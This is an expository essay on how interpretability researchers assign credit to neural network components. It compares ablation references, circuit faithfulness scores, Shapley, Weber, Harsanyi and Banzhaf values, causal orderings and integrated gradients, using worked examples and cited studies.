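Li and Janson compared six replacements on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, ablating one head or MLP layer at a time and measuring how far the model's predictions moved. For the median component, the learned constant did 11 percent as much damage as zeros, 18 percent as much as resampling, 33 percent as much as the mean, and 89 percent as much as a patch from a prompt with different names. Like zeros, the constant carries no information about the prompt, so losing that information cannot explain the extra damage from zeros. For a typical component, almost nine-tenths of the zero-ablation score therefore came from using zeros as the replacement.

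The ranking of components also changed. Its rank correlation with counterfactual patching was 0.59 when zeros replaced the removed component, about 0.83 for means and resampling, and 0.91 for learned constants.

Similar differences appear in tests of circuits, which are small sets of components or connections thought to carry out a task. A common test ablates everything outside the circuit and reports the circuit's faithfulness, the percentage of the original logit difference that remains. In coalition terms, this is v(circuit) divided by v(all). The best-known circuit for the John-and-Mary task originally scored 87 percent. Miller and colleagues varied the reference, whether they ablated components or connections, and which word positions they ablated. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent and others below 0. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and mean-ablation scores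 rose as the average included more prompts.

Li and Janson found that the choice of replacement also changes how this hand-built circuit compares with alternatives. When learned constants replaced the removed components, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent less error than the hand-built one. With the other replacements, automated search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85 percent less error.

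The choice of replacement also affects where a fact appears to be stored. When GPT-2 XL completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", researchers can disrupt the landmark's name and then restore some layers to see which ones recover "Paris". Li and Janson did this for many facts. When they used random noise for the disruption, the best window of five attention layers recovered 20 percent of the lost probability. With a learned constant, the best window recovered 43 percent, while the middle layers recovered less than they had with noise.

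More recent studies report closer agreement, at least between replacing components with zeros and with means. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits from five models of up to 4 billion parameters and measured accuracy on six tasks. The accuracy losses from the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers, and of 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of single neurons. But these circuits contained tens of components or hundreds to thousands of neurons, so differences between individual scores could cancel out.

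Two replacements can also give similar scores because their values are close. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1 percent of units most responsive to each of many grammatical patterns in seven models, replacing their activations with either zeros or means. In five models, the accuracy losses under the two replacements correlated at 0.988 or higher. Mean activations in those models were at most 0.0001 in magnitude, so replacing with the mean was almost the same as replacing with zero. In GPT-2, where the means were often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.54.

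Replacing heads with zeros can also give confusing results for a group of heads. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that one group in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model retained 70 percent of the model's accuracy when all the other heads were set to zero, yet zeroing that group alone reduced accuracy by only 6 percent. Backup heads could explain this, but so could the removal of heads that normally interfere with the group.

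Results from a larger model show which conclusions still hold when the replacement changes. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected the 0.1 percent of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that seemed most important for a task. They then ablated these neurons and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on other tasks of the same type.

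| Type of task | Patch from an altered prompt | Mean | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Under all three references, neurons mattered more for tasks of their own type than for other tasks, which was the study's main finding. But patching caused two to eight times as much loss as using means or zeros, and the ranking of language and formal reasoning reversed between means and zeros. Han and colleagues expected patching to do the most damage because it drives the model towards a wrong answer. They had also selected the neurons with an approximation of patching, which may have widened the gap.

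### The scale of the output

The scores also depend on the output measure, even when the reference stays the same. With the reference (1, 1), the product's coalition values are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so the interaction is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Taking logarithms of the values makes the interaction log 6 − log 3 − log 2 + log 1 = 0, and it is also zero for any other reference whose values are positive.

Whether two heads interact can also depend on whether the effect is measured in logits or probability. The two identical heads described earlier were additive in logits but not in probability, and the reverse also happens. Suppose the probability of the right name is 50 percent with neither head, 70 percent with either one and 90 percent with both. The heads are additive in probability, but the corresponding logit differences are 0, 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20, which give an interaction of +0.50.

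If we measure performance by accuracy, heads with additive effects can look like backups for each other. Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong names is 3, and two heads contribute 2 each. Removing either head leaves a difference of 1, so the model still outputs the right name, but removing both leaves −1, so it outputs the wrong one.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the values in the same order. In the AND case, only the second head added changes the value, whatever the scale. In the OR case, only the first does. But the interaction of −3 in the running example disappears on a scale that turns its coalition values of 0, 5, 6 and 8 into 0, 2, 3 and 5, which makes the heads additive.

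The score also depends on how we average over prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and a circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100 percent of the average logit difference. But if we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75 and 200, which average about 138. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher scores for the John-and-Mary circuit, which recovered tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts.

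### The case for a specific contrast

The best argument for a particular reference is that it matches the comparison the researcher cares about. A researcher asking why the model chose "Mary" rather than "John" can use a prompt that is as similar as possible but has "John" as the right answer. Using a different reference changes the question, so the resulting scores do not contradict the original ones.

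Koenen and Wright (2024) make this argument for input features in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. They trained a network on simulated data in which the output was the sum of four terms, including a variable with a mean of 2. On average, that variable contributes about 2 when measured from zero and about 0 when measured from its own mean. Both answers are correct, and they attribute much of the disagreement among attribution methods to differences of this kind.

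A reference close to the original values can also reduce the interaction. If the reference for the product is (2.9, 1.9), each variable changes by only 0.1. The main effects are 0.19 and 0.29, and the interaction is 0.01, or 2 percent of the total. Changing a prompt rarely produces such small steps, since even one different word can alter many activations considerably.

Li and Janson defend learned constants, rather than patches from contrasting prompts, as the standard choice. They argue that good contrasting prompts take ingenuity to construct and may not exist for broad behaviours. A patch from a similar prompt can also leave useful information in place. The case for learned constants is that no other replacement that is independent of the prompt does less damage on average. But the constant that does the least damage depends on the dataset and the measure of damage, and it can change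 when other components are removed. Learned constants are suited to measuring how much a network needs a component's information, which is a different question from why it produced one name rather than another.

The contrasting prompt and the output scale together determine every coalition value and every interaction. The contrast alone may not identify a single prompt, because swapping the two names and introducing new ones are both reasonable ways to change the answer. The contrast also doesn't determine how to divide an interaction among components. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) shows that common methods divide interactions differently.

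## How many ways are there to share a joint effect?

Heads A and B have a total effect of 8 and an interaction of −3. That total can be divided between them in more than one way, even when the reference, prompt and output scale are fixed. Restoring A first gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 2, while restoring B first gives A 3 and B 5, so the order determines which head ranks higher.

The researcher can also average the two orders. If A goes first with probability p, A's score is 3 + 3p and B's is 5 − 3p. As p goes from 0 to 1, the scores move along a line segment from (3, 5) to (6, 2), and A's score is higher than B's once p exceeds 1/3. The Shapley value is the midpoint, (4.5, 3.5), where p = 1/2. A split such as (10, −2) also adds up to 8, but it lies outside the segment because A gets at most 6 in either order.

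The range of scores can be wide in a real model. In GPT-2 small, head L9H9 scores 2.575 if it is the first component restored (denoising) and 0.294 if it is the last (noising). A researcher can give it any score in between by taking a weighted average over such orders.

### Averaging over orders

For any number of components, the Weber set contains every split that results from giving each order a probability and averaging the credits using those probabilities. It is named after Robert Weber, who studied such averages in *Probabilistic values for games* (1988). Every split in the set is complete, because each order gives a complete split and averaging equal totals leaves the total unchanged. *On Decomposition of Solutions for Coalitional Games* (Kroupa, 2019) defines the set geometrically as the smallest convex shape that contains the splits from all the orders.

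The three-component game from earlier has a small Weber set. Its behaviour is 6 when A and B are active without C, and 0 otherwise.

| Order of restoration | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Each of the other four orders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all six (Shapley value) | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The Weber set is the triangle whose corners are (0, 6, −6), (6, 0, −6) and (0, 0, 0). It includes the split that gives every component zero credit, even though C cancels an effect of 6. This split is complete because the total effect is 0.

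### Sharing the dividends

A researcher can instead start from the Harsanyi dividends, which here are +6 for AB and −6 for ABC. The Harsanyi set contains every split that divides each group's dividend among its members in non-negative shares adding up to 1. The shares can differ from group to group. These splits are complete too, because the dividends of all non-empty groups sum to v(all) − v(none) and each is fully divided among the group's members. Equal shares give A and B 6/2 − 6/3 = 1 each and give C −6/3 = −2. This split is again the Shapley value.

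The two constructions agree because every order is also a way of sharing dividends. When components return one at a time, a group's dividend first appears when its last member returns, so that member gets all of it. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) uses this argument to prove that the Weber set lies inside the Harsanyi set, also called the selectope. *The selectope for cooperative games* (Derks, Haller and Peters, 2000) had already established this relation. If the order is random, a component's share of a dividend is its probability of coming last in that group. When all orders are equally likely, every member has the same chance of coming last, so the shares are equal.

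However, some ways of sharing dividends do not correspond to any distribution over orders. Suppose A gets the whole +6 of AB and B gets the whole −6 of ABC. The resulting split, (6, −6, 0), belongs to the Harsanyi set. But adding B raises the behaviour by 6 when A is active without C, and otherwise has no effect. Any average of B's effects is therefore zero or positive, so no distribution over orders can give B a score of −6.

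No distribution over orders can give B all of ABC's dividend but less than all of AB's. To get all of ABC's dividend, B must always come last of the three, so it also always comes after A and gets all of AB's dividend. In general, a component that comes last in a group also comes last in every subgroup that contains it, so its share can never rise as the group grows. With three components, any shares that meet this condition come from some distribution over orders, but this is not always true with four, as one of Dehez's examples shows.

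In the three-component game, the Harsanyi set has three times the area of the Weber set, and A's score ranges from −6 to 6 in the Harsanyi set but only from 0 to 6 in the Weber set. With two components, the sets are always the same. Dehez shows that they are also the same for larger games if no joint dividend is negative, and reversing all the signs gives the same result if none is positive. The sets can differ when positive and negative dividends overlap, as they do when C cancels what A and B produce.

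The division (6, −6, 0) gives B a large negative score, although B never reduces the behaviour. Someone could still defend it on the grounds that the dividend of ABC does not belong to any one component, so assigning it to B is as justified as assigning it to C. Scores in the Weber set are easier to defend because each is an average of changes that an experiment can measure.

A weighted Shapley value is a more modest departure from equal shares. It gives each component one fixed weight and divides every dividend in proportion to the weights. Dehez notes that such splits always lie in the Weber set. If B has twice the weight of A in the two-head example, B takes −2 of the interaction and A takes −1, so A scores 5 and B scores 3. A larger weight does not always raise a component's score. Here it lowers B's because the interaction is negative.

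### Which averages add up to the total?

Leave-one-out and add-one-in scores are both probabilistic values, although neither comes from a distribution over orders. In a probabilistic value, each component has its own probability distribution over sets of the other components, and its score is its average effect when added to a set drawn from that distribution. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* that for leave-one-out scores, all the probability is on the set of all other components. For add-one-in scores, it is all on the empty set.

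Weber proved that a probabilistic value is complete for every game exactly when it comes from a distribution over orders. We have already seen that order averages are complete. To see why no other probabilistic value is complete for every game, we draw an arrow from each set S to every set formed by adding one component to S. We label the arrow that adds component i with the probability that i's score gives to S, and treat these labels as amounts of a fluid.

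When we add up all the scores, each unit flowing into a set S adds v(S) and each unit flowing out subtracts it. The total must equal v(all) − v(none) whatever the coalition values are. So inflow must equal outflow at every set in between, with one unit leaving the empty set and one unit reaching the full set. We can split any such flow into paths from the empty set to the full set. Each path adds the components one at a time, so it defines an order, and the amount flowing along it is that order's probability.

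For the two heads, leave-one-out scoring puts one unit of flow on the step from A to AB and another on the step from B to AB, but none on the steps into A or B. Two units reach the full set instead of one, so the scores don't add up to the total effect.

The theorem is about rules that are complete for all coalition values. Other probabilistic values can still add up to the total in particular cases, and all of them do in an additive network. The split (6, −6, 0) is complete without being an order average, which is consistent with the theorem because no probabilistic value can give B a negative score in that game.

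### The Banzhaf value and random ablations

The Banzhaf value, which originated as a measure of voting power, is a component's average effect over all sets of the other components, weighting every set equally. Each component in the three-component game has four such sets. A's effects are 0, 6, 0 and 0, so A scores 1.5, and so does B. C's effects are 0, 0, 0 and −6, so C scores −1.5. These scores sum to 1.5, but the total effect is 0.

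The discrepancy arises because the Banzhaf value gives each member of a group of k components 1/2^(k−1) of the group's dividend. The shares in a pair add up to the full dividend, but those in a trio add up to only three-quarters of it, and those in a group of five to 5/16. Here the shares total 6 − 0.75 × 6 = 1.5.

In return, the Banzhaf value has a useful property that the Shapley value lacks. Gevaert and Saeys explain that when two players merge into one, the merged player's Banzhaf value is the sum of their previous values. If a researcher treats A and B as a single component, its Banzhaf value is 3, the sum of their separate values of 1.5 each. Its Shapley value is also 3, but the separate Shapley values sum to only 2. This matters for networks because the researcher decides how finely to divide them. However, merging A and B still changes C's Banzhaf value, from −1.5 to −3.

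The Banzhaf value is also what a researcher gets by fitting a linear model to certain random ablations. Suppose each run keeps every component with probability p, independently of the others, and a least-squares regression predicts the behaviour from which components were kept. Because the choices are independent, the coefficient of component i is simply the average behaviour when i is kept minus the average when it is removed. That difference is i's average effect when each other component is present with probability p. A set of k other components, out of n in total, therefore has the weight

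p^k × (1 − p)^(n − 1 − k).

At p = 1/2 all sets have equal weight, which gives the Banzhaf value. As p approaches 1, the coefficients approach leave-one-out scores, and as p approaches 0 they approach add-one-in scores. In the three-component game, the coefficients of A and B are each 6p(1 − p), because each has an effect only when the other is present and C is absent. C's coefficient is −6p².

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
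|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, 10 percent kept | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.06 | 1.02 |
| Regression, 50 percent kept (Banzhaf value) | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Regression, 90 percent kept | 0.54 | 0.54 | −4.86 | −3.78 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

C looks almost irrelevant when runs keep 10 percent of the components and dominates when they keep 90 percent. Shah and colleagues ablated 5 or 10 percent of the components in image classifiers, so their regressions are close to the 90 percent case. The regression weights describe what components do in a nearly intact network, and a regression on heavier ablations could rank the same components differently.

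Averaging the regression coefficients over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. If every component arrives at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1, all orders are equally likely, and when a component arrives at time p, each of the others is already present with probability p. For C, the average of −6p² is −2, as in the table.

None of these regressions can reverse the ranking of heads A and B in the two-head example. The coefficients are 6 − 3p for A and 5 − 3p for B, so A's is larger by 1 at every p. A rule can rank B above A only if it treats the two heads differently, for instance by usually restoring B first, and there has to be a reason for that difference in treatment.

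### Orders from causal structure

One possible reason to favor some orders over others is that some variables cause others. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) proposed averaging only over orders that fit known causal relationships among the input features. Researchers can place known causes before their effects to explain the output by root causes, or after them to explain it by immediate causes.

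They tested the first option on a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used only orders in which age, sex, native country and race came before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, which leaves one in 495 of all possible orders. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict later features such as occupation and working hours.

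Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, give a simpler case, in which the season affects the temperature and a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone. Suppose learning the season lowers the expected number of rentals by 100, and learning the temperature lowers it by 120 in all. If the season comes first, it gets −100 and the temperature gets −20. If the temperature comes first, it gets −120, because the season then adds nothing. The ordinary Shapley value is −50 for the season and −70 for the temperature.

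Restricting the orders can also reduce computation. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) show that in some settings asymmetric values can be calculated exactly in polynomial time, even though calculating ordinary Shapley values is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method for them probably doesn't exist.

The main objection to assuming an order is that it changes the scores even when the earlier input has no effect on the later one. Heskes and colleagues use a network that computes XOR of two independent, evenly distributed inputs. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If a researcher assumes that the first input precedes the second but has no influence on it, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2. They prefer to keep all orders equally likely and put the causal knowledge into the coalition values, by asking what happens when someone sets a feature to its value. *cc-Shapley*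 (Martin and Haufe, 2026) also uses interventions instead of a restricted order. In its simulated diabetes test, ordinary Shapley values count a high-carbohydrate breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because the meal offers another explanation for high blood glucose. With the intervention, the breakfast gets a score of zero.

### Does the forward pass supply an order?

In a transformer's forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction, earlier layers can influence later ones but not the reverse. Layer order may therefore seem like the natural order for restoring the heads.

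The argument for asymmetric values doesn't apply directly to network components, because it concerns causes in the data. Frye and colleagues distinguish their approach from work that treats the model's computation as the causal process and finds ordinary Shapley values sufficient. Sets of components that skip layers also have coalition values, since an experimenter can restore a late head while keeping every earlier one at the reference.

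Layer order doesn't even settle whether the early or the late part of a chain gets the credit. Suppose an early head passes a name to a late head, which writes it to the output, so that the two form an AND worth 8. If we restore the early head first, the late head is still fixed at its reference and can't respond, so the late head gets all 8 when it is restored. In the bike example, by contrast, the root cause gained from going first, because learning the season changed the expected temperature before the actual temperature was known. If heads outside the coalition recompute their outputs from their inputs instead of staying fixed, restoring the early head also reactivates the late one, and the early head gets all 8.

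The zero-strength objection applies here too. Suppose A is in layer 3 and B is in layer 5, neither uses the other's output, and swapping their layers would leave all four coalition values unchanged. Layer order gives (6, 2) before the swap and (3, 5) after it, even though the heads behave the same way.

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the forward pass does not order them. *shapr* (2025) describes software that handles the equivalent problem for input features by letting users arrange them in groups, with a fixed order between groups and none within them. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so treating each layer as a group still leaves about 10^104 possible orders.

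Using a single order is easier to justify when the question specifies that order. An engineer who plans to shrink a network by deleting heads in a fixed sequence needs to know how much each deletion reduces performance after the previous ones. If the engineer deletes B before A, performance drops by 2 for B and then by 6 for A. An average over other orders would include deletion sequences that the engineer does not plan to use.

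## Do axioms single out one correct split?

An engineer who plans to delete components in a fixed sequence has a reason to prefer that order. Researchers without such a plan often average over all orders, which gives each component its Shapley value. Many defend this choice with a theorem that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, which shows that only this rule for dividing credit satisfies four reasonable-sounding conditions, or axioms. *TopoSHAP* (2026), which explains models of graph-like data, adopts the Shapley value for this reason.

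### Shapley's theorem

The axioms apply to a rule that turns any set of coalition values into one score per component.

- Completeness: the scores add up to the total effect.
- Symmetry: two components get the same score if adding either one to any set that contains neither always gives the same value.
- Null player: a component gets zero if adding it never changes the value.
- Additivity: if one set of coalition values is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

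*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof that only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms. Apart from the constant v(none), any set of coalition values is a sum of all-or-nothing unanimity games, each multiplied by its group's dividend. In each of these games, components outside the group never change the value, so they get zero by the null player axiom. The group's k members are interchangeable, so they get equal scores by symmetry. Those scores add up to the dividend by completeness, so each member gets 1/k of it. By additivity, a component's total score is the sum of its scores in these games, which is its Shapley value.

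Heads A and B are not interchangeable overall, since A produces 6 alone and B produces 5. But they are interchangeable within the joint effect of −3, because neither contributes to it alone and whichever is added second contributes −3. The symmetry axiom therefore gives each head −1.5. The theorem arrives at this disputed equal split by assuming that interchangeable components should get equal shares.

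Without symmetry, the other three axioms permit any fixed way of dividing each group's dividend among its members, as long as the shares add up to 1. If the shares are also non-negative, this is the Harsanyi set again. In 1985, the economist H. Peyton Young showed that a monotonicity condition can replace both additivity and the null player axiom, though symmetry is still needed. Under this condition, a component's score cannot fall unless at least one of its effects on other sets falls.

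### Do the axioms suit network components?

Additivity is useful in practice. A head's score for the logit difference is its score for the logit of "Mary" minus its score for the logit of "John", and its score for the average logit difference over a set of prompts is the average of its scores on each prompt. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that attribution forces a function into a linear form, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the function already has.

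However, the proof applies additivity to pieces that nobody has measured. One piece has a behaviour of 0 with either head alone and −3 with both, which no experiment on the two heads shows. A researcher who thinks B merely fills in for A might want to assign the whole −3 to B, and has little reason to accept that the −3 should be divided as if it had occurred by itself.

Completeness gives the scores a fixed scale, but it can lower them when components are redundant. *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) gives an example with two teams of four players, in which each team has the value of its best active member. The first team has one player worth 4 and three worth 1, and the second has one worth 7 and three worth 6. The player worth 7 has a Shapley value of only 2.5, against 3.25 for the player worth 4, because it adds just 1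 whenever a teammate is already active.

Chang and colleagues propose ignoring negative interactions, which raises the two scores to 7 and 4. For heads A and B, their rule gives the add-one-in scores, which add up to more than the total. In the three-component game, where C cancels what A and B produce, the rule gives C a score of zero. The rule measures a component's potential to raise the output, so it suits redundant components better than components that suppress one another. Chang and colleagues warn that ignoring negative interactions can misrepresent a variable when decreases in the output matter.

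The null player axiom is the hardest to dispute. If no later layer uses a head's output, the head should get no credit. But a component that is used can also score zero. In the XOR example anchored at (0, 0), splitting the interaction equally cancels each input's individual effect, so both inputs score zero, even though either one alone would switch the output on.

The symmetry axiom allows only the coalition values to affect the split. If two heads have the same effects, they get equal credit, regardless of which is in the earlier layer or which one normally performs the task. Aaron Fisher's *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* gives a medical example of why such facts might matter. A physical examination can greatly change a doctor's estimate of whether an arm is broken, but it may add nothing after an x-ray. Doctors almost always examine the arm first,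 so an average that gives both orders equal weight underestimates how much the examination contributes in practice.

Fisher was responding to Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP, a popular application of Shapley values to input features. They had claimed in 2017 that their conditions gave a unique answer without requiring symmetry. Fisher proved that any weighting of the orders satisfies those conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample using the product of three inputs, each changing from 0 to 1. Adding the inputs in a fixed order meets the conditions but gives the last input all the credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each input a third.

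Fisher still considers equal weights a reasonable default when there is no outside information, such as when debugging a model. Another argument for equal weights is that the scores should not depend on whether a researcher counts gains from the empty network or losses from the intact one. Suppose a rule adds A first with probability p. Applied to removals, the same rule removes A first with probability p, which is equivalent to adding A last with probability p. The two calculations agree only if p = 1/2, so for two heads this requirement selects the Shapley value.

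Requiring the same result for gains and losses does not single out one split for three components. Giving half the weight to the order A, B, C and half to its reverse also meets this requirement. In the three-component game, this gives scores of 0, 3 and −3, while the Shapley value gives 1, 1 and −2.

### One theorem, many Shapley values

Accepting all four axioms gives a unique answer only for a given set of coalition values. Sundararajan and Najmi list several ways researchers had defined these values for the same model. Some retrained the model without the missing features, some replaced those features with a baseline, and others averaged the model's output over data that matched the features still present. Each definition has its own unique Shapley value. Because the results can differ greatly, Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" as a reason for choosing one.

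They demonstrated this with a linear model, trained on records from 442 diabetes patients, that used only three of the ten available features. The seven unused features had Shapley values of zero when absent features were set to baseline values, but non-zero values when the model's output was averaged over patients who matched on the present features. The null player axiom holds in both cases because it applies to the coalition values, not to the model. Adding an unused feature to a coalition can change the average because it changes which patients match.

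A similar ambiguity arises inside networks when a method divides credit one layer at a time. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each changing from 0 to 1. If it first computes x1·x2 and then multiplies the result by x3, a layer-by-layer method gives half the credit to x3 and half to the intermediate product. It then splits the product's half equally between x1 and x2, so the scores for x1, x2 and x3 are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network multiplies x2 and x3 first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each step uses the Shapley value, yet neither result equals the Shapley value of the whole function, which gives each input 1/3.

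### Activations that change gradually

Shapley's theorem treats each component as either present or absent. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced for neural networks in 2017, instead changes all the variables together, along a straight line from the reference to the actual input. The score of a variable is

(actual value − reference value) × the average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line.

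Take f = xy², with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). At a fraction t of the way along the line, both variables equal t. The derivative with respect to x is y² = t², which averages 1/3. The derivative with respect to y is 2xy = 2t², which averages 2/3.

| Method | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Change x first, then y | 0 | 1 |
| Change y first, then x | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 |

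Both the Shapley value and integrated gradients are complete and linear, and both give zero to unused variables. They can still give different scores because the Shapley value depends only on the function's values at the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), while integrated gradients also uses the points in between. The functions xy and xy² have the same values at the corners, so the Shapley value gives them the same scores. Integrated gradients gives 1/2 and 1/2 for xy but not for xy².

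The methods agree on xy because each variable appears only to the first power. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that five axioms single out one method for sums of such products, even with arbitrary functions of single variables added. They also proved that the axioms allow more than one method for functions outside that class, such as xy².

Sundararajan and Najmi explain how one method turns into the other. They divide the change in each variable into m equal steps, treat each step as a separate player, and add up the Shapley values of each variable's steps. For xy², this gives x a score of (2m + 1)/(6m). The score is 1/2 with one step, 5/12 with two and 0.35 with ten, and it approaches 1/3 as the steps get smaller. So the methods differ only in how finely they divide the changes.

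Removing either variable reduces the output to zero, which supports giving x and y equal shares. But raising x by 1 percent raises the output by 1 percent, while raising y by 1 percent raises it by about 2 percent, which supports a ratio of 1 to 2.

That ratio also depends on where we measure the activation. Suppose a neuron receives y and outputs z = y², which the network then multiplies by x. If we treat x and y as the variables, integrated gradients gives x a score of 1/3. If we treat x and z as the variables, the function is xz and x gets 1/2. The Shapley value of x is 1/2 either way, because it uses only the endpoints.

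### Rules for sharing synergies

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes both methods as rules for distributing synergies, which are the terms of the anchored decomposition with the reference as the anchor. The Shapley value divides each synergy equally among its variables. Integrated gradients first expands the function into monomials (products of powers), then divides each monomial in proportion to its exponents. In xy², the exponents are 1 and 2, so x gets 1/3 and y gets 2/3.

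If a method is linear and its scores for a function's Taylor polynomials converge to its scores for the function itself, then the way it divides credit for monomials determines its scores for all smooth functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think that dividing a monomial's credit in proportion to the exponents is fairer than dividing it equally. For x^100·y, with both variables going from 0 to 2, integrated gradients gives x 100/101 of the credit, while the Shapley value gives it half. But they think a single best method is unlikely to exist, because different sets of axioms lead to different unique methods.

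Some weaker principles allow more than one rule. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proposes three: a variable keeps all of its independent effect, only the members of a group share that group's interaction, and together those members get all of it. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both satisfy all three. Leave-one-out scores don't, because they count an interaction once for every member of the group.

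### Uniqueness claims for integrated gradients

The original argument for integrated gradients had two steps. The first was that a set of common axioms permits only path methods, which add up gradients along some path from the reference to the input. The second was that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) recounts counterexamples that other researchers found to both steps. The second step fails because symmetry constrains a path only when two variables have the same reference value and the same actual value. A path that is straight in those cases and bends in all others also preserves symmetry.

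Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the first step by also requiring that no variable gets a negative score if the function never decreases on the way to the input. The methods that satisfy this condition along with completeness, linearity and the null player axiom are exactly the averages over monotone paths, on which no variable turns back. These averages are the continuous counterpart of the Weber set. For xy², x can still get any score from 0 to 1, so more conditions are needed to single out one split. The 2025 paper gives four sets of conditions that each lead to integrated gradients.

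| Methods considered | Conditions that single out integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Those that use a single monotone path | Symmetry; scores that don't depend on a variable's units or zero point |
| All | Completeness; linearity; no negative scores for non-decreasing functions; independence from units and zero point; scores proportional to the variables when the function depends only on their sum |
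| All | Completeness; linearity; null player; a larger gradient everywhere never means a lower score per unit of change |
| All | Monomials divided by exponent; continuity under Taylor approximation |

The function (x1 + x2)³ illustrates the second and third sets. If x1 goes from 0 to 5 and x2 from 0 to 1, the output rises by 216. Integrated gradients gives the variables 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as their changes. The two gradients are equal everywhere, so each variable gets the same credit per unit, 36. The Shapley value gives 170 and 46, which violates both conditions. It also fails the first set because it averages over several paths, and the fourth because it ignores exponents.

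These theorems show what a researcher must accept to get integrated gradients. They give someone who prefers equal shares little reason to accept it, and the fourth set of axioms simply states the sharing rule. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for dividing a return among investors than for dividing a prediction among inputs. They take the extra conditions to indicate where the method is suitable, and they think a single best method is unlikely.

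Other papers keep the general approach but change the path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) shows that axioms determine the scores once the path is fixed, and treats the choice of path as the remaining question. The method in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows a causal graph that the user supplies and satisfies all but one of the axioms the paper examines.

### Is a stated convention enough?

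The best-developed case for integrated gradients inside networks comes from *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, which used the method to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. An activation is a vector, so we can rotate the coordinates until it lies along the first axis and all its other coordinates are zero. *Interpretability* argues that the first coordinate should then get all the credit. Integrated gradients meets this requirement when the reference is zero, because its straight path from the reference to the activation stays on that axis. A bent path leaves the axis and can give credit to coordinates that are zero at both ends.

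This argument excludes other methods only if we require the same path in every coordinate system. After the rotation, only the first coordinate differs from its reference, so a recalculated Shapley value also gives it all the credit. The argument is also more relevant to directions in the residual stream than to attention heads, because the architecture already divides a layer into heads and an experimenter can switch each one separately. Apollo Research left the choice of reference unresolved. It combined scores across prompts by taking their root mean square, and the combined scores are no longer complete.

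A more modest defence of attribution is that it needs only a clearly stated convention. Sarpong and Commey hold that every method makes assumptions and that scores have meaning only relative to them. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions. On this view, two researchers who get different scores for xy² are using different definitions of a share, not disagreeing about the function.

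A convention can also be useful without being uniquely correct. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) used arithmetic problems to estimate Shapley values for the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that sends each piece of text through a few of these specialised subnetworks. On school mathematics problems, where the model was normally about 65 percent accurate, removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14 percent, while removing the 40 highest-scoring ones reduced it to zero. The scores clearly separated important experts from unimportant ones, but this is weak evidence for equal shares in particular because other sharing rules might have separated them just as well.

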